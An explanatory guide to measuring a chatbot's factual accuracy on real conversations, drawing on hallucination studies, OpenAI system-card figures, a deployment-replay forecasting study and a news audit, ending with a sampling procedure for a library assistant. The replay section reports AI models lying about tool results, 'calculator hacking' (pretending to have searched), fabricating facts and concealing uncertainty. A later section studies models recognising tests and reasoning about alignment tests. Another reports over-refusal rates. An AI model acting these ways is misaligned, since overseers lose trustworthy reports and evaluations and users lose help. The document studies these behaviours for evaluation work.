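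Accuracy on real conversations is hard to measure mainly because real questions come without reference answers. Someone has to work out the right answer to each question afterwards, using the rules in force when the borrower asked it. Some answers can't be checked later. For example, "Is the book I reserved in yet?" had a right answer at 3 p.m. on Tuesday, but the catalogue may keep no record of it. Other messages, such as "ok thanks", contain no question. If 20 of the 100 messages are of these two kinds, the 4 errors are 5% of the 80 answers that staff could check.

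A grader can also check a reply without a reference answer, for example by searching the web or comparing the reply with the passages the assistant retrieved. These methods take less work than writing a reference answer, but with either one the grader can pass an answer taken from an outdated page.

#### AuthenHallu

In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) graded real conversations by hand. Their dataset, AuthenHallu, has 400 conversations of two exchanges each, in which people talked to 25 models between April and August 2023. They found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 exchanges (31.4%).

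In 157 of those exchanges (19.6% of all exchanges), the reply conflicted with the facts. In another 85, it conflicted with the user's request, as when someone asked how to make amphetamine and the model described what amphetamine is. In the other 9, it contradicted itself or the earlier conversation.

The 31.4% comes from a filtered sample, so it isn't an estimate for all use of those models, even in 2023. Ren and colleagues began with a million conversations and kept only those that were in English, had exactly two exchanges and met limits on length. They also dropped groups of conversations that were mostly about writing stories or code, because such replies are hard to grade objectively. Then they grouped the remaining 25,600 or so by topic and took the ones closest to the centre of each group. This gives a good spread of typical conversations but leaves out unusual ones, which may have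 a different error rate. Models have also improved so much since 2023 that the figure is no guide to current ones.

People also found it hard to grade without reference answers. Three people independently graded the first 200 conversations, and one person graded the second 200. Agreement among the three was 0.591 on a version of kappa for more than two graders. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, two people graded short answers against references, and their agreement was 0.95.

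Ren and colleagues then tried six language models as graders, without search or references. Qwen 3 32B, the best at judging single exchanges, caught about 162 of the 251 hallucinations and wrongly flagged about 94 other exchanges, so more than a third of its flags were wrong. In total it flagged about 256 of the 800 exchanges (32.0%), almost exactly the rate that people found, because false alarms offset misses, as in the cardiology audit.

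#### A Korean financial assistant

Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *K-FinHallu*, report a field test of a financial assistant that was already in service. Their estimate is that 21.9% of its responses contained a hallucination. They reached it in three steps:

1. Human assessors looked at 2,265 responses and flagged 960 as having some kind of error.
2. Experts inspected 434 of the 960 in detail and confirmed 224 of those, or 51.6%, as hallucinations.
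3. Applying 51.6% to all 960 gives about 495 hallucinations, which is 21.9% of 2,265.

The third step assumes that the 434 inspected responses were typical of the 960 flagged responses. If the assessors sent the most suspicious cases to the experts first, the estimate is too high. Without that assumption, the rate could be from 9.9%, if none of the other 526 contained a hallucination, to 33.1%, if all of them did. The calculation also assumes that the assessors missed no hallucinations in the 1,305 responses they didn't flag. The library could test both assumptions by choosing responses for inspection at random and including some that nobody flagged.

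Here too, the rate depends on what counts as a hallucination. The 224 hallucinations include 11 refusals to answer questions that the documents covered and 21 irrelevant replies. Without those, the same calculation gives about 18.8%. But Cho and colleagues list outdated reference documents as a separate kind of error, so an answer like "fourteen days", taken from an old page, might not count as a hallucination even though it would give a customer the wrong rule.

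The most useful result for someone writing a test may be the mix of errors. Cho and colleagues also had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash answer questions from 404 prepared dialogues, and had another model grade the answers:

| Share of all hallucinations | Prepared dialogues | Deployed assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Refused although the documents had the answer | 67% | 5% |
| Answered although the documents had no answer | 21% | 29% |
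| Added something the documents don't support | 5% | 37% |
| Contradicted the documents or the conversation | 7% | 20% |
| Gave an irrelevant reply | 1% | 9% |

The two columns aren't a controlled comparison, because nearly all the refusals in the first column came from GPT-4o, and the deployed system may have used a different model with different instructions. But a team that planned its tests from the prepared dialogues would have focused mostly on over-refusal, which was the rarest problem in deployment.

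#### OpenAI's tests on ChatGPT prompts

For its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A language model with web access then checked the replies for factual errors. OpenAI reports the share of claims that are wrong and the share of responses with at least one major error.

With browsing on, GPT-5.2 Thinking had a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five subject areas, including law, finance and news. This is presumably the rate per claim, because OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), reports that 6.1% of whole answers contained an error with search on and 12.0% with search off. The figures for GPT-5.1 were 8.8% and 12.7%, so the improvement was larger with search on.

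A chart for earlier models, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, has both rates side by side:

| Model | Wrong claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-5, main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |

Neither rate can be calculated from the other. GPT-5's thinking model made about 7.5 claims per response. If each claim had an independent 4.5% chance of being wrong, about 29% of responses would contain an error. Only 4.8% contained a major error, so the model's errors must have been mostly minor, concentrated in a few responses, or both. Models can also rank differently on the two rates. o3's claims were slightly more accurate than GPT-4o's, but more of its responses contained a major error, perhaps partly because it made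 more claims per response. The rate per response is closer to what a user experiences, because the correct claims in a response don't help someone who acts on a wrong one.

OpenAI acknowledges that its graders may make mistakes, so an operator who wants the true rate would need to correct for them. The prompts resemble real use, but OpenAI generated new answers instead of grading the ones users received. It ran GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting in a research environment, which may behave a little differently from ChatGPT.

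### Conversations that users flagged

Many chatbots have a button for reporting a bad answer. Flagged conversations are easy to collect, and each comes with a hint about what was wrong, which partly makes up for the missing reference answer.

The GPT-6 Astra system card describes a test made from ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. OpenAI has the new model answer the same conversations and measures whether each reply contains any error and whether it repeats the error the user flagged. The second measure is much easier to grade, because the grader only has to look for one known false statement. However, the score on it can improve while the answers stay wrong. If a borrower had flagged "fourteen days" and the new model answered "ten days", which is also wrong, the reply would pass the second measure and fail the first.

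GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was much less likely to repeat the flagged ones, particularly at low reasoning settings. The conversations were chosen as likely to cause hallucinations, so OpenAI warns against treating the error rates as production rates. The comparison may also be unfair to Sol if Sol's users flagged some of the errors.

Flags also miss the errors that users don't notice. Suppose that 120 of the library's 3,000 answers in a month are wrong. Borrowers flag 12 of them, along with 8 right answers that they dislike or disbelieve:

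- The share of conversations flagged is 0.7%.
- The share of flagged answers that are really wrong is 60%.
- The true error rate is 4%.

Staff cannot calculate the third figure from the first two. The errors borrowers flag are also likely to be the obvious ones. A borrower who believes "fourteen days" has no reason to complain until the fine arrives, and even then may never go back to the chat to report the error. Someone who remembers the old rule may also flag the correct answer, "seven days". Staff should therefore check each flag against the documents before they treat it as an error.

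OpenAI's published figures also came with very little detail. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, a report for *Fortune*, Forlini (2026) found that the hallucination rate for Astra in OpenAI's launch announcement changed from 4.2% to 2% and back within about a day. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. A spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the setup and the run. That is a reasonable explanation for a score of 80%, but a few points of variation are as large as the entire 4.2% hallucination rate.

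Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card has "barely any details about the evaluation" behind OpenAI's internal hallucination test and omits even the number of test items. Their complaint is fair, because the difference between 4.2% and 2% would be about two answers on a test of 100 items and 220 on a test of 10,000. Astra did better than Sol in every version of the figures, so the ranking is more reliable than the rates.

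### Replaying past conversations with a new model

A random sample measures the accuracy of the present system, but an operator usually wants to know about a new version before releasing it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that OpenAI published in June 2026. It has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
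2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of bad behaviour.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind, and count how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast for the new model.
5. After the release, apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model, and compare the results with the forecast.

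The fifth step is what most tests lack. It turns a test result into a prediction that can fail.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who hadn't agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample therefore doesn't represent all use of ChatGPT.

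The study tracked 20 categories of misconduct, such as producing sexual content, encouraging delusions or lying about what a tool returned. None of them is ordinary factual error. Using the method to measure accuracy therefore goes beyond what the study tested, and the results below support that use only indirectly.

#### How good the forecasts were

The method was good at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Across three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of disallowed content in a category changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replaying conversations predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of them (92%). OpenAI's usual test, which uses difficult prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved, predicted 7 correctly (54%), hardly better than guessing. Thirteen cases is a small sample, but the result fits the earlier point that questions selected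 for past failures are a poor guide to overall rates.

Predicting the rates themselves was harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, gives a median error of 1.5 times, meaning that a typical forecast for a behaviour that occurred 10 times in 100,000 replies would be 15 or about 7. These are four of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

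| Behaviour | Previous model's rate | Forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The first forecast was very good, but the last was too low by a factor of 21. In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browsing tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues attributed most of their large errors to differences between the replay and the real product, such as the software used to run the model. When they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, the results should have matched its real rates, but for some categories they were far off.

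To be useful, the replays must forecast the new model's behaviour better than the simple assumption that it will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. They were closer than that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score over all 20 was slightly worse. OpenAI emphasises that the replays were closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. An operator most needs to know about those changes, but nobody knows before the release which categories they will be in. In the other nine categories, the replays were closer in only 3.

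The team registered its first set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and revised it in April, after the model's release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. It later found two mistakes in the comparison figures. One was the old rate for fabricated facts, recorded as 74 instead of 268, which had made the replays look better. The team deserves credit for publishing these corrections, which it could do only because the forecasts were on record.

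#### Whether models recognise tests

A model that can tell a test from real use might behave better on the test. To measure whether models can tell the difference, Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 many conversations and asked it which were tests. It identified 98.9% to 100% of the items in each group of ordinary tests, often from obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It labeled replayed conversations as tests about as often as real ones (5.1% and 5.4%).

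A model that can recognise a test when asked doesn't necessarily think about being tested while it answers. Mentions of an alignment test appeared in GPT-5.2's written reasoning in 27% of cases in tests designed to tempt a model into scheming, but never in a mathematics test or a set of research questions. Its reasoning on those two tests included mentions of being graded or monitored in about 1% of answers, compared with 0.1% in real conversations. The risk that a model behaves differently in a factual test is therefore real but probably small. The library can reduce it further by using borrowers' own wording, such as "dvd how many days", which doesn't look much like an exam question.

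#### Public conversations

Outsiders can't replay ChatGPT's private records, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. They replayed 100,000 of the conversations with each of three models. The forecasts missed the real rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. They were right about which of two models would behave better 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This makes them weak evidence about any single comparison, but useful to an auditor who has nothing better. It is rather surprising that the method works at all, because people wrote these messages to much older models.

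#### Using replays to measure accuracy

OpenAI suggests that the method could estimate "any deployment-time model property", which would include factual accuracy. This is worth trying because errors are far more common than misconduct, so the samples can be much smaller. If 4% of answers are wrong, 500 replays will contain about 20 errors, while a behaviour that occurs 35 times in 100,000 replies probably wouldn't appear at all.

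The evidence so far is less encouraging. The category closest to factual error was fabricating facts, and its rate rose when it had been forecast to fall sharply. Even that category includes only cases where the model presents something as true although its own reasoning indicates that it isn't. It wouldn't include an assistant that gives the old DVD rule because it found the old page, since that would be an honest mistake.

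A matching forecast also doesn't show that the measured rate of factual errors is correct. Williams and colleagues used the same grader before and after each release. If a grader misses about half of all factual errors both times, the forecast and the outcome will agree on a rate that is about half the true one. Measuring the true rate still requires someone to establish the right answers.

Two problems remain. First, the method replays only one reply, so the rest of the conversation still contains what the old assistant wrote. If the old assistant told a borrower "fourteen days" two messages earlier, the new one has to deal with that mistake. This is worth testing, but it differs from what a new borrower would experience. In early experiments, however, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful benefit from simulating several turns. Second, the documents may have changed since the original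 conversation. For a fair comparison, the library should give both versions of its assistant today's documents and grade both against today's rules.

### Audits from outside

An outside auditor has no access to users' conversations or the product's internals, but is independent and tests what the public can use.

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest audits of this kind. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news in 14 languages. Journalists evaluated more than 3,000 answers in June and July 2025. The criteria included accuracy, sourcing, separating opinion from fact and providing context, according to ASIS International.

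The audit's best-known result is that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue, but not all of these issues were factual errors. According to The Sofia Globe's *Study*, a news report on the audit, 31% of answers had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20% had major accuracy problems. Some of the errors were very plain, such as ChatGPT naming Pope Francis as the current pope months after he had died, according to The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*.

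Gemini raised the total considerably, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing. If each assistant gave a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%. The overall figure of 45% is therefore too high for users of those three and too low for users of Gemini.

The audit can't show how often people get wrong answers when they ask about the news. The broadcasters used common news questions, such as "What is the Ukraine minerals deal?", an example from the German broadcaster DW. These questions are realistic, but nobody outside the companies knows what share of users ask them. The graders also had an interest in the outcome, because the assistants use broadcasters' journalism and compete with broadcasters for audiences. Journalists are still well placed to judge whether an answer misrepresents the news, and the accuracy of some claims, such as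 who is pope, doesn't depend on who checks them.

An earlier BBC study, in February 2025, found significant issues in more than half of the answers it checked. The later audit found them in 45%, which suggests some improvement, but it covered many more countries and languages, so the two figures don't measure a trend very well.

A single audit also goes out of date quickly. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* mentions that the EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. But in July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 figures, although the companies had replaced their models several times by then. Repeated audits, like Full Fact's daily questions, are more useful for tracking a product that keeps changing.

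### A procedure for the library

The library can combine a fixed set of test questions with a monthly check of real conversations. The fixed set measures accuracy the same way before and after each change to the assistant, and the conversations show what the fixed set has missed.

1. **Keep the fixed set in two parts.** The main part covers the kinds of question that borrowers are known to ask. The second part contains past failures. Report the two scores separately, because adding a batch of failures to the main part would lower the score even if the assistant hadn't changed.
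2. **Draw 100 conversations at random each month.** Choose one of the borrower's messages at random from each, so that a long conversation doesn't count many times over. Remove names and card numbers first, and tell borrowers on the website that staff may review conversations.
3. **Write the reference before reading the reply.** One member of staff sees the conversation up to the borrower's message, finds the answer in the documents that applied that day, and records the source. If the documents have no answer, the reference is to decline. Messages that nobody can check go into a separate count.
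4. **Have someone else grade the reply.** This person marks it right, wrong, incomplete, correctly declined or wrongly declined, and notes the topic.
5. **Publish the rate with its interval.** If 82 of the 100 messages are checkable and 5 replies are wrong, the error rate is 6.1%, with an interval from 2.6% to 13.5%. After six months, there might be 24 errors in 480 checkable replies. That is 5%, with an interval from 3.4% to 7.3%, as long as the assistant stayed much the same.
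6. **Handle flagged conversations separately.** Staff should check all of them, since there will be only about 20 a month, but leave them out of the monthly rate unless the random draw happens to include them.
7. **Turn each new failure into test questions.** This is described below.
8. **Replay before every release.** Put the last two or three months' sampled messages to both the old and the new version, with the current documents. Staff need to look closely only at the messages where the two replies differ in substance or where the rule has changed, because they have already graded the old replies. Write down the error rate expected for the new version and compare it with the next month's sample.

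Suppose one of the five wrong replies answered "can i print from my phone" by describing an app that the library doesn't have. Staff look for the cause and find that no document mentions printing, so the assistant should have declined. They add a page about printing, which changes the right answer to "Yes, by emailing the file to the front desk".

Then they write several questions. One is the borrower's own message, word for word. Another asks the same thing in different words, and a third asks about scanning, which the new page doesn't cover, so the assistant should still decline to answer. The borrower's message goes into the part for past failures. The main part had no questions about printing, so staff also add a few ordinary ones there, without first checking which ones the assistant gets wrong.

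As with a fixed test, staff can't use the five messages they have just corrected to estimate the new error rate. They need new conversations for that.

Staff shouldn't react too strongly to one month's results either. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misconduct often varied more from week to week for the same model than between one model and the next, although changes to the product's instructions may explain some of that variation. At the library, a rise from 3 errors one month to 7 the next could be due to chance or the start of the school holidays.

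Staff can also use the topics noted in step 4 to work out each topic's share of real use, and reweight the main part of the fixed set to match. Suppose the reweighted test then gives an error rate of 4%, while six months of conversations give 8%. If the difference is too large to be chance, the test is missing something. Staff can sort the wrong replies from the conversations into those on topics the test lacks, those on familiar topics in unfamiliar wording, and those that came late in a long conversation. They can then write the next questions for the largest group.
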